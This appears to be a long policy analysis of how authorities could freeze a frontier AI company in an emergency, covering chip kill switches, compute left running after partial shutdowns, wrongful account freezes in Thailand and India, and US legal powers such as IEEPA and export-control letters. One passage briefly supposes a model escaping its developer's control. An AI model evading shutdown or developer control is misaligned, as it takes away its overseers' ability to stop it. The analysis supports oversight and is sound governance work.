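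A successful power cut stops only one site. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is "no single plug to pull". Cutting off one site may be enough to stop a training run that needs one large cluster, but if a model serves the public from a dozen places, the authority would have to repeat the whole process at each.

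### Could someone switch off the chips themselves?

If a chipmaker could disable its accelerators remotely, it would matter much less who owned the building or supplied its power. No major chipmaker is known to sell AI accelerators that can be disabled this way.

Milder controls exist. Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, sells software that divides one chip among several virtual machines and reduces performance if it finds no valid licence. But the licence check protects Nvidia's income from that software, and a company can train a model without the software. In December 2025 Nvidia also announced optional software for monitoring a fleet of chips, including their locations, and repeated that its chips have no kill switch.

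Researchers have proposed chips that need a renewable licence to keep working. In a design James Petrie described in 2024, software built into the chip would allow a set amount of computing, then block any more until the owner supplied a new, digitally signed licence. The chip would not need an internet connection. The authority would freeze a company by refusing to renew its licences.

A freeze of this kind would take effect only when the current licence ran out. If each licence allowed a week of computing and an emergency could begin at any point in that week, the chips would run for an average of three and a half days after the order. Daily licences would cut the average to 12 hours, but a fault in the licensing system could then stop every licensed chip within a day, including those in hospitals and other places unconnected to the emergency. The freeze would not stop chips sold before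 the scheme began unless their owners had installed the new software.

Lawmakers have focused more on finding AI chips than on shutting them down. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, mainly to catch smuggling to China. This could help a regulator find a hidden cluster, but the regulator would need another way to shut it down.

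Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches built into chips would be a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile states to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether chips it sold there contained tracking or shutdown functions.

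The security objection to remote disabling is strong, because anyone who stole the ability to stop an AI company's accelerators in an emergency could also stop them at any other time. Cloud providers already carry a similar risk, since someone who took over a provider's control plane could shut down its customers' machines. But each provider controls only its own machines, while a flaw in one chipmaker's switch could affect most of the industry. Remote disabling might someday help with company-owned sites, but a regulator facing an emergency now could not rely on it.

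### How much computing happens before the last machine stops

Even if a freeze reaches 80% of a company's accelerators within a day, its success can depend heavily on how long the other 20% keep running.

Suppose an AI company has 100,000 accelerators. One supplier stops 50,000 of them after 4.6 hours, about the time it took Fable 5 to go offline after the June 2026 order. A slower supplier stops another 30,000 after 24 hours. The last 20,000 are on a site the company owns, and the authority needs 14 days to get and carry out a court order to stop them. The computing the company can still do is the number of accelerators in each group multiplied by the hours they run, added across the three groups.

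| Group | Accelerators | Hours until they stop | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supplier | 50,000 | 4.6 | 230,000 |
| Second supplier | 30,000 | 24 | 720,000 |
| Company's own site | 20,000 | 336 | 6,720,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 7,670,000 |

In the 14 days after the order, the company still gets 7.67 million accelerator-hours, 88% of them from the site it owns. The whole fleet would do that much computing in just over three days. With no freeze, the fleet would have done 33.6 million accelerator-hours over the 14 days, so the freeze prevents about 77% of the computing.

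If the first supplier stopped its machines instantly, the company's remaining accelerator-hours would fall by only 3%. If the authority could close the owned site in two days instead of 14, they would fall by three-quarters, to 1.91 million. On these numbers, a regulator with a limited budget for preparation should spend it on closing the owned site faster.

The remaining computing could be enough to train a capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.8 million accelerator-hours. The owned site in the example could supply more than twice that in 14 days if its chips were comparable. A current frontier model would probably need far more, but a company might use the time to finish a training run that was nearly complete.

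The total counts every accelerator-hour as equally dangerous, but some may be more dangerous than others. If the dangerous training run is on the first supplier's machines and the owned site only processes data, most of the risk could be gone after 4.6 hours, provided the company could not move the run to its own site. The total would then greatly understate the freeze's success. The authority could lower the risk further by finding out which machines hold the run's checkpoints and stopping those first.

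Accelerator-hours are also a poor measure when the danger comes from a model the company has already trained, because running one copy takes little compute. A freeze could stop 99% of the company's accelerators and still leave enough to run the dangerous model.

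## How often do freezes hit the wrong party?

Freezes have no single error rate, because few authorities count wrongful freezes. Indian banks, for example, freeze accounts that have received stolen money, but the number of innocent people affected is unknown, according to The Telegraph Online's *Digital minefield*. Canada's bankers knew of no account frozen in error in 2022, but customers had little chance to report errors.

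Authorities publish error rates less often than they publish how many accounts they froze, how many people complained and how many accounts they released. Estimating an error rate would require checking a random sample of the frozen accounts. Neither Thailand nor India, which have the largest recent freezing campaigns, is known to have done this.

### How an accurate screen can be mostly wrong

Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers, and five of them are training a model that the government has banned. The provider screens every customer, correctly flagging all five targets and wrongly flagging 1% of the others, or about 100 customers. Only five of the roughly 105 flagged customers are real targets, a precision of under 5%. If the provider suspended everyone it flagged, about 20 innocent customers would lose their service for each real target.

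Although the screen misses no targets and is right about 99% of customers, it flags far more innocent customers than targets. Innocent customers outnumber targets by about 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false matches for each target. Statisticians call the share of targets in the whole group the base rate.

The same calculation works for any screen. If N customers include T targets, and the screen catches a share h of the targets and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, then:

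precision = hT / (hT + f(N − T))

In the example, the provider could improve precision by lowering f, but not by catching more targets, because h is already 1. If a second reviewer cleared nine out of ten of the innocent customers on the list, about ten of them would remain and precision would rise to a third.

The provider could also screen fewer customers. If only 50 customers rent enough accelerators for the banned training, and the five targets are among them, the same 1% error rate would wrongly flag less than one customer on average, and precision would be above 90%. Cloud providers are well placed to do this because they record each customer's hardware and hours of use. A bank looking for scammers can't narrow its search this way, since a scammer's account can look much like a shopkeeper's.

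Banks face a similar problem when they compare customers' names with a sanctions list. Very few customers are on the list, but many may share a name with someone who is, so a bank should expect many false matches. If an employee compares the dates of birth and clears the customer in five minutes, the bank has wasted some time and perhaps delayed a payment, but it hasn't wrongly frozen an account. Anyone quoting an error rate for sanctions screening therefore needs to say whether it counts alerts or frozen accounts.

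### Thailand's shopkeepers

In September 2025, many Thai shopkeepers and street vendors lost access to their bank accounts. The authorities were pursuing mule accounts, which scammers use to receive stolen money and pass it on. Banks and police traced the money from one account to the next and froze what they could, hoping to return it to the victims.

They froze accounts broadly because they usually started late. Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand, said in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) that victims take about 20 hours on average to realise they have been scammed and report it. By then the scammers may have moved the money several times or spent it.

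Scammers had also begun to launder the stolen money differently. Instead of passing all of it through mule accounts, they increasingly bought goods from ordinary online vendors and resold them for cash, according to The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025). The trace then led to a vendor who had sold someone an electrical appliance. The trace was correct, since stolen money had entered the vendor's account, but it was a mistake to treat the vendor as part of the scam.

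Some innocent vendors had their accounts frozen for reasons other than tracing. A police commander said that banks automatically freeze accounts that suddenly receive large sums from unusual sources, which can also catch an honest business on a day of high sales. Some of the alarm came from a problem unrelated to scams, when several banks failed to update their end-of-day balances on 1 September. In other cases, customers saw a negative balance because the police had ordered the bank to hold more money than the account contained.

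The digital ministry's top civil servant, Wisit Wisitsora-at, said that banks were holding only the suspicious sum and that customers could use the rest of their money, according to The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025). But Thai PBS World reported that many small retailers had complained of being unable to make transactions or reach their own money. Some banks may have frozen more than the rules required. Also, if most of a vendor's balance came from one suspicious sale, holding only that sum would have nearly the same effect as freezing the whole account.

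The freezes also affected people whose accounts still worked, and a count of wrongly frozen accounts would leave out these effects. Some shops put up signs refusing bank transfers, and customers queued at cash machines. The Bank of Thailand later confirmed that fear of the freezes had caused unusual cash withdrawals in September 2025, and said that payments returned to normal by October, according to Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

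#### Three million suspensions

The campaign's best-known figure is three million suspended accounts. It is the Bank of Thailand's running total up to July 2025, according to The Nation's *Bank of Thailand to limit daily transfers to 50,000 baht* (2025), so it does not cover September. The Nation does not give a start date. An earlier count by the central bank and other agencies began in March 2023, according to the Bangkok Post, and this one may have begun then too.

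The same announcement mentioned 177,000 accounts "linked to fraudulent activities". I suspect this figure actually counts people, and the three million counts their accounts. If so, the ratio between them doesn't mean that only 6% of the suspensions were right. Thairath Online's *DE Ministry Cracks Down on Over 3.5 Million Horse Accounts* (2026) ("horse account" is a literal translation of the Thai term for a mule account) puts the two figures at 246,000 and 3.56 million by the end of March 2026, which would be about 14 accounts per person. It describes both figures as totals of suspended accounts, but they can't both be.

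The 3.56 million accounts held about 8 billion baht, an average of roughly 2,250 baht ($67). Most of them probably contained very little, so suspending them did more to prevent future scams than to recover stolen money.

Other Thai officials publish much lower totals. The digital ministry counted 1,183,326 accounts frozen over "abnormal transactions" between November 2023 and January 2026, according to The Nation's *Digital ministry freezes 1.18 million mule accounts* (2026). A government spokesperson said over 351,000 mule accounts were closed between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). The agencies may be using different definitions and periods. None of these totals comes with a count of accounts frozen or closed by mistake.

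#### How many accounts did the banks release?

The Bank of Thailand said banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September, the week of the complaints, which officials said was not a significant increase. It also said officials reviewed just over 100 cases on Sunday 14 September and released 11 (The Nation, *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis*, 2025). Wisit said more than 1,300 people had asked the authorities to unblock an account and 300 of them had supplied the necessary information. Officials had released about 10% of those 300 cases, a similar proportion.

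Does this mean that about a tenth of the suspensions were wrong? There are several reasons to doubt it.

The people who complained were not a random sample. An honest vendor is more likely to phone a government hotline than a scammer is, so mistakes should be more common among the complaints than among all 10,000 suspended accounts. On the other hand, about 1,000 of the people who complained did not give enough information to check, and some honest people may not have complained at all.

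It is also unclear what happened to the other 89 or so cases. The Nation reports that most had a direct link to the stolen money. But in Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025), Daranee said that because of "verification limitations", only 11 accounts were released immediately, which suggests some of the others were still waiting for a check.

Even a completed check may have looked for a link to stolen money rather than for wrongdoing by the account holder. A vendor who unknowingly sold a phone to a scammer has such a link. If officials refused to release the vendor's account for that reason, they would have counted the suspension as correct even though the vendor was innocent.

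#### Faster release, wider freezes

On 15 September the Bank of Thailand and the Thai Bankers' Association promised that if customers contacted their bank and turned out to have no link to fraud, their accounts would be released within four hours, or one working day at most. This had previously taken three to seven days. According to Khaosod English, banks would review appeals in three sessions a day, at 11 am, 3 pm and 7 pm, and take no more than two hours over each. A vendor who complained late in the evening would presumably have to wait until the next morning.

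These are targets, and the Bank of Thailand does not seem to have published how long releases took afterwards. Still, the change suggests that much of the earlier delay was waiting time, since officials should not need days to check whether a customer's transactions looked normal and whether the name was on a watchlist.

A year later Thailand was planning a broader freeze. Under draft rules described in Khaosod English's *DE Minister Steps Up Crackdown on Online Scammers* (2026), every bank would block a person's accounts as soon as one bank identified that person as a mule. The authorities could also suspend risky accounts before any victim complained. Customers suspended by mistake could call a hotline to prove who they were. The broader freeze should catch more scammers, but each mistake would do more harm because the customer would also lose access to accounts at other banks.

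### India's ten layers

India has automated much of the tracing. When a victim reports a fraud, a national system that connects police forces and banks follows the money from account to account and marks as much of the stolen sum as it can find. Investigators place the account that received the victim's money in the first layer, any account it paid in the second, and so on.

In *Problem With CFCFRMS*, the lawyer Vikram Singh Kushwaha (2026) describes an architecture firm in Kochi that lost access to more than 1.35 million rupees in two bank accounts. The bank said only that the police in Mumbai had ordered the freeze after a complaint from a man in Gujarat, and the police did not answer the firm's calls or emails. It later emerged that the system had flagged two transactions, in layers nine and ten of the money trail. One was an advance from a genuine client, and the other was the firm moving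 its own money.

Precision is likely to fall with each layer, because money spreads out as people spend it. If every account in the trail paid three others, the tenth layer alone would contain almost 20,000 accounts. A real trace should stop much earlier, once it has found all the stolen money, but some of the accounts it reaches before then may belong to people who were simply paid for something. In The Indian Express' *Cyber fraud hit you?*, the cyber expert Ritesh Bhatia said that it makes sense to block the first two layers, where large sums move, but that blocking later accounts over a few thousand rupees is "just causing harassment".

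A busy shop may also appear in several money trails at once. The Indian Express describes a shop owner in Shirdi whose customer had paid with stolen money. Five agencies from different parts of India blocked the owner's account over five separate fraud cases. The owner had to deal with seven police stations in three states and took nearly two months to get the account back.

#### Freezing the sum instead of the account

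Indian police also froze more money than was in dispute. Kushwaha says a bank could freeze an account holding hundreds of thousands of rupees over a disputed ten. According to Law.asia, the Madras High Court ruled in 2024 that agencies may not freeze an entire account without stating the suspected amount. In January 2026 India's home ministry issued a procedure that makes a lien the normal measure. A lien holds only the disputed sum and lets the customer use the rest.

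Kushwaha considers this a real improvement but says police and banks follow it unevenly. The procedure is an administrative instruction, not a law, and banks have tended to carry out whatever order the police send. Customers still get no notice and usually learn of the freeze when a payment fails. Banks must lift a hold on a disputed sum below 50,000 rupees after 90 days unless a court has ordered the hold to continue, but holds on larger sums have no such limit.

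A lien does not help much when the disputed money is most of what the customer has. The Indian Express' *Bank account frozen in cybercrime probe?* reports the case of a man who sold a property and transferred the ownership. Investigators then alleged that part of the buyer's money came from a fraud, and the bank froze the seller's account, so he could not use the payment.

#### What the Indian figures count

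Banks across India froze nearly 2.7 million accounts in about 20 months, according to a Telugu-language article, ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ ఖాతాల బాధితులకు భారీ ఊరట* (2026), which names no source for the figure. That would be about 4,400 a day. Kushwaha writes that thousands of people with no connection to any crime have their accounts frozen every day. If both figures are right, roughly half or more of the frozen accounts belonged to innocent people. That seems possible, but neither figure is well enough supported to rely on.

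Releases are better documented. The government of Gujarat told its state assembly that the authorities had unfrozen 247,587 accounts in 2024 and 37,182 in 2025, according to DeshGujarat's *Over 2.84 Lakh Bank Accounts Unfrozen in 2 Years via Cyber Helpline* (2026). The government did not say how many accounts had been frozen, so we can't tell what share were released. The fall could mean that the police made fewer mistakes in 2025, froze fewer accounts, or had already cleared a backlog. The police had earlier announced that they had unfrozen about 27,000 accounts after complaints of wrongful freezing, according to DeshGujarat's *Gujarat Police unfreezes 27,000 bank accounts wrongfully frozen due to cyber crimes*. The police may have had good reason to freeze some of the other accounts for a while.

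Police in Mumbai had received 2,337 grievances through a new national portal and resolved 2,169 of them (93%) by unblocking the account, compared with about 10% in Thailand. These rates can't be compared directly as error rates because the reviews differed. The Thai reviewers were deciding over a single weekend whether an account had any link to stolen money, and they may have kept some accounts frozen that Mumbai's police would have unblocked. Police in Mumbai had longer to verify each case, and could presumably unblock the account of a shopkeeper who had received stolen money innocently.

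Nationwide, the portal had received 93,041 grievances and the police had acted on 60,638 of them, according to a government report to the Supreme Court described in Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026). Acting on a grievance could mean refusing to release the account.

| Who counted | What they counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Thailand, 14 September 2025 | 11 accounts released | Just over 100 cases reviewed |
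| Thai digital ministry, September 2025 | About 30 accounts released | 300 complaints with enough information, from over 1,300 |
| Mumbai police, 2026 | 2,169 accounts unblocked | 2,337 grievances |
| Indian government, October 2026 | 60,638 grievances acted on | 93,041 grievances |
| Gujarat government, 2024 and 2025 | 284,769 accounts unfrozen | Total frozen not given |

India may soon have better numbers. In August 2026 the Supreme Court told the government to report how many grievances people had filed and how many the authorities had settled, for each state and bank, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams* (2026). Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of frozen accounts and the reason for each release.

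### Removals from sanctions lists

The United Nations, the European Union and the United States remove people and companies from their sanctions lists for many reasons besides a mistaken designation, so the share removed is not a measure of how often designations were wrong. The person may have died, the company may have closed, or a sanctioned owner may have sold the business. The target may have stopped doing whatever led to the designation, which is often what the sanctions were for. Governments also lift sanctions as part of diplomatic agreements, whether or not the original evidence was sound.

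A court defeat is stronger evidence of an error, but the error may be procedural, and the person may still have been the right target. If a court cancels a designation because officials did not give adequate reasons, the officials may be able to designate the same person again with better ones.

Staying on a list also does not show that a designation was right. Some people cannot afford a lawyer, and others have little reason to apply to be removed because they have no assets in the country that listed them.

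Freezes of single firms are equally hard to interpret. The UK lifted its freeze on Landsbanki and the US lifted its controls on Fable 5, but lifting a measure is not an admission that it was wrong to impose it. Counting errors would require reading the reasons for each decision, which governments do not always publish.

### DEBT Box: the right company, on false statements

In the US case against DEBT Box, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, froze the company it meant to freeze, but there was a problem with what its lawyers had told the judge.

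DEBT Box, whose legal name is Digital Licensing Inc., sold software licences that were supposed to let customers mine digital assets. The SEC sued it in a federal court in Utah in July 2023, alleging that it had defrauded investors of nearly $50 million by selling unregistered securities. The agency also asked for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until the court can hear both sides. It applied ex parte, meaning without telling DEBT Box, so the company could not reply.

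The SEC's lawyers claimed that the defendants were trying to move assets, according to Blockworks' *A federal judge says SEC lawyers lied*. This is a common reason for freezing assets without warning. Judge Robert Shelby granted the freeze order, and the court put a receiver in charge of the company.

Judge Shelby later dissolved the freeze. At the end of November 2023, about four months after granting it, the judge ordered the SEC to explain why the court should not penalise the agency. The judge expressed concern that the SEC had made "materially false and misleading representations" to get the freeze (Fortune, 2023). In January 2024 the SEC conceded that its lawyers "should have been more forthcoming with the Court" but argued that a penalty was unnecessary (Fortune, 2024).

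On 18 March 2024 Judge Shelby found that the SEC had acted in bad faith and sanctioned it, writing that its conduct had "substantially undermined the integrity of these proceedings", according to Fortune (2024). The judge also refused to let the SEC drop the case while keeping the right to sue again. The court then ordered the agency to pay other parties in the case, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024).

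None of these rulings decided whether DEBT Box had defrauded anyone. A freeze can be wrongful even if the company is guilty, if the authority gets it by misleading the court. According to Ballard Spahr, such an order immediately stops the business, panics customers and damages the company's reputation.

One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. DEBT Box is unusual because a judge investigated the false statements and published the findings. If a frozen company runs out of money or settles before anyone checks the facts, a similar error might never become known.

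### Which errors would carry over to an AI company

An order that named one AI company would avoid most of the errors in Thailand and India, so a precision of 5% or a release rate of 93% is almost no guide to how likely such an order is to be wrong. These figures are more relevant to a freeze that picks its targets by screening, such as the automated sweep in which Google mistakenly suspended Railway.

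A named order can still rest on wrong facts. DEBT Box is the closest comparison. In an emergency, officials might tell a judge that a model is about to help someone attack a power grid. The judge would have to decide within hours, probably without hearing from the company and without the expertise to test the claim. The officials could be honest but wrong, because they had misunderstood a technical report or relied on a competitor that had. Some outside experts thought officials had overreacted to Amazon's report on Fable 5.

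Linking the wrong accounts is a smaller danger, but it remains even when the order names the company. An AI company pays thousands of employees, landlords and suppliers. If banks traced its money the way Thai and Indian banks trace stolen money, they would reach innocent people in the first layer of transfers. The order should cover what the company owns, not what it has already paid to others. Cloud providers could similarly mistake an account that exchanges a lot of data with the company for one of its own, when it might belong to a large business that uses the company's model.

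I think the most likely error is freezing too much. India's solution was to hold the disputed sum and release the rest, which works because rupees are interchangeable. Machines are not, so a provider that can't tell which ones a training run is using may have to stop the whole cluster, including the part that serves hospitals or software companies.

Mistakes about an AI company would probably also take longer to correct. A Thai bank can aim to clear a shopkeeper within four hours because most of the evidence is in the account's transactions. To clear an AI company, officials would have to agree that its model was not dangerous, or had never been, which took most of 19 days for Fable 5.

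## Which laws would allow a freeze?

No US law appears to let officials stop an American company from training a model in the United States simply because the model is dangerous. Officials would have to use laws written for foreign enemies, exports, fraud or war. Several of these let them act very quickly without warning the company, but most cover only part of what a regulator might want to stop.

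In the table, "access" means customers' use of a model.

| Power | Who may use it | Against whom, and the test | Notice first? | How long | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President, usually through OFAC | Property with a foreign interest, in an emergency that comes largely from abroad | No | No fixed end, but the President must renew the emergency yearly | Money and compute; access is doubtful |
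| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | A named company whose exports pose a specified risk | No | Until further notice | Foreigners' access |
| Temporary denial order | Commerce Department | Anyone likely to break export law | No | 180 days, renewable | Exports of chips and technology |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | Commerce Department | Foreign data centres that serve companies from China and other restricted countries | Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence | No end date | Compute rented outside the US |
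| Ex parte restraining order | A federal judge | A defendant, to prevent immediate and irreparable harm | No | 14 days, usually extendable once | Money, compute and access |
| Defense Production Act | The President | Companies whose goods or services national defence needs | No | Depends on the order | Perhaps compute |
| Wartime communications powers | The President | Communications facilities, in a war or threat of war | No | Up to six months after the threat ends | Perhaps network connections |
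| EU AI Act | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models that break the rules or pose a systemic risk | Usually | Until the Commission lifts it | Access in the EU |
| Australia's critical infrastructure law | Home affairs minister | Infrastructure firms, in a serious incident they can't or won't handle | Usually | 20 days | Perhaps compute in Australia |
| UK freezing order | HM Treasury | Foreign governments or residents who threaten the economy, lives or property | No | Two years, if Parliament approves within 28 days | Money |
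| UK emergency regulations | Ministers | Anyone, if existing law is too weak or slow for a serious emergency | No | 30 days, if Parliament approves | Money, compute and access |

### Sanctions need a foreign threat

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most US sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Each new threat requires its own declaration. The President can then block the use or transfer of any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", according to the statute's text in OFAC's *International Emergency Economic Powers*. Such property could include a bank account or a lease on a cluster of accelerators.

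Where it applies, IEEPA suits an emergency well. The President can block property while officials are still investigating, before they have proved their case. The President should consult Congress beforehand where possible and must report to it immediately afterwards, but does not have to warn the target. Anyone who complies in good faith is immune from lawsuits for doing so. A cloud provider that shut off a blocked AI company would therefore have the kind of legal protection that Canadian banks had in 2022.

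But a US company training a model in Virginia with American staff looks like a domestic threat. The government could argue that the real danger comes from foreign hackers who are using the model or trying to steal it. That argument would be plausible if officials had evidence of a foreign attack, but much weaker if they feared that the model might escape its developer's control.

Officials would also have to find a foreign interest in the property. A foreign customer clearly has an interest in its own contract with the company, but this might only allow the government to block that contract. Foreign shareholders might not be enough either, because owning shares in a company is different from owning its machines. But courts have read "any interest" broadly. In 2001 the Treasury blocked the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, while it investigated suspected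 links to terrorism. A federal appeals court upheld the government's reading of the statute, reasoning that foreigners could have an interest in the charity's money even though an American corporation held legal title to it. An AI company, however, does not hold its money for the benefit of foreigners as an international charity might.

The existing sanctions programme for cyberattacks, which the Treasury used against Funnull, has covered only foreign persons since President Trump narrowed it in June 2025. To block an American developer, the President would probably need to sign a new order, which lawyers could draft in advance.

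IEEPA is less suitable for cutting off customers' access to a model. The law bars the President from restricting the import or export of "information or informational materials", apart from some that other export laws already control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that a model and its answers arguably fall within this exemption, and that IEEPA is a weaker basis for the June order than export controls. The exemption would matter less for a bank account or a data-centre lease.

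#### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, but it did not change the power to block property. The majority read IEEPA's other powers as covering sanctions on foreigners and control of "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). A government lawyer could quote that phrase to support a freeze on an American AI company that sells abroad.

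The company's lawyers could cite the same case, because Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for actions of extraordinary economic or political significance. They considered it significant that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years. No President has used it to shut down a leading American technology company either. But this part of the opinion did not have a majority, and the statute expressly allows blocking property, so the doctrine would probably be a weaker objection to a freeze than to tariffs.

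### The letter of June 2026

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Such a letter tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something, and it takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the June letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

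Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from providing the models to any foreign person without a licence "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter gave no reason for the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The department lifted the restriction after 18 days, on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

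The letter relied on two legal provisions, and it is doubtful whether either one covers what the department did.

The first is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by "informing a person that a license is required". But the text on GovInfo applies this to technology that the government has already identified through a separate process that includes public comment. The letter came three days after the two models' release, so the government is very unlikely to have sought public comment on them by name. It might argue that they belong to a broader category it had already identified.

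The second provision concerns foreign military intelligence. The department may require a licence for an export if there is an "unacceptable risk" that it will support the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under the BIS regulation, officials review applications for these licences with a presumption that they will refuse. The countries do not include Canada or the UK, yet the June letter covered every foreign person in the world. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says that using this provision for a worldwide restriction is unprecedented.

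#### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers. When someone in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia and gets an answer, the provisions apply only if that exchange counts as an export or similar transfer.

The model's weights, its answers and access to the running model are best considered separately. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses the model online. A restriction on the weights alone would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the problem.

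Export rules are harder to apply to the model's answers. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled cyberweapon might count. But most answers are harmless, and the June letter did not identify any particular kind of answer. To justify a ban on every foreign user, the government would have to show that the model's safeguards could not reliably stop dangerous answers.

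Export controls fit access to the running model least well, even though that access is what the letter restricted. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the software or its source code. Giving technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

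The government's best reply involves distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If users can extract much of a model's ability through its answers, giving them access starts to resemble a transfer of technology. In a similar case, however, the export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreign person in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

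A company would be unwise to rely on these arguments and ignore such a letter, because the penalties are severe and a court might take months to decide who was right. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but still complied within hours. In an emergency, a legally doubtful letter may therefore work as quickly as a lawful one.

#### What a letter could not stop

An export-control letter can't directly stop a training run inside the United States. If American staff train a model on American machines and nobody sends it abroad, there is no export to restrict. A letter could bar foreign engineers from accessing the weights, which might slow work at a company that employs many of them. It could not freeze the company's bank account or require a cloud provider to switch off machines used only by Americans.

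Unlike Anthropic in June, a developer with reliable nationality checks could comply with a similar letter and keep serving its American customers. The government would then need a different power to take the model offline completely.

### What if a company ignored the letter?

The Commerce Department has a stronger measure, the temporary denial order, which takes away a company's right to take part in exports. An assistant secretary of the department can issue it at BIS's request, without hearing from the company, if it is needed to prevent an "imminent violation" of export law. Other companies in the United States and abroad must then stop supplying the company with the items the order covers.

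A violation can count as "imminent" if it is either close in time or merely likely, and BIS need not know when it will happen, according to eCFR's *Temporary denials*. To show this, BIS can point to an earlier violation that was deliberate, secret or likely to happen again. A company that openly kept serving foreign users after receiving a letter like the June one would probably meet this test.

The order lasts up to 180 days. The department can renew it more than once, for up to a year at a time if the company appears to break the rules repeatedly. The company can appeal at any point, but the order stays in force during the appeal. An administrative law judge has 10 working days to recommend a decision, and a senior official has another five to make it, so even a successful appeal could take three weeks.

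A temporary denial order would hurt a developer that was waiting for chips to reach a data centre abroad. It would have much less effect on a developer whose chips were already running in Texas, since that developer could use them without exporting anything. The order also would not require banks to freeze that developer's ordinary domestic payments.

BIS can also suspend or revoke existing export licences, according to eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*. This could interrupt deliveries to foreign sites, but it would not physically stop the machines already there.

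### The rule on remote access to chips

Since 19 November 2026, US export controls have covered some computing power that companies rent abroad. Before then, for example, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

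The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". BIS scores each chip by doubling its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations and multiplying by the number of bits in each operation, then adds up the scores of all the chips. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This is a small cluster for the leading developers, which use the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s or more.

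BIS counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its work across sites that share computing resources. The rule also covers indirect access through an intermediary. BIS expects chip suppliers to collect records of the data centre's checks on its own customers, to show that the suppliers did not know of a prohibited use. If the data centre refuses to provide these records, that counts against the supplier. The records could also help officials trace machines rented through a reseller.

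A data centre operator needs permission to start providing restricted computing, even on chips it installed before the rule took effect, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That period ends on 17 February 2027. BIS will decide each application case by case.

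It is unclear what happens to an operator that has applied for a licence but still has none on that date. Under the rule, operators that carry on without permission risk "future export restrictions", but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists the consequences of an unsuccessful application as an unresolved question. A foreign operator that already has all the chips it needs might not care much about losing future deliveries.

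Three months is far too slow for an emergency. The rule also lets BIS send "is informed" letters to individual companies about exports of specified items, which officials might use to act faster against a supplier. But they would still depend on foreign operators to switch off the machines.

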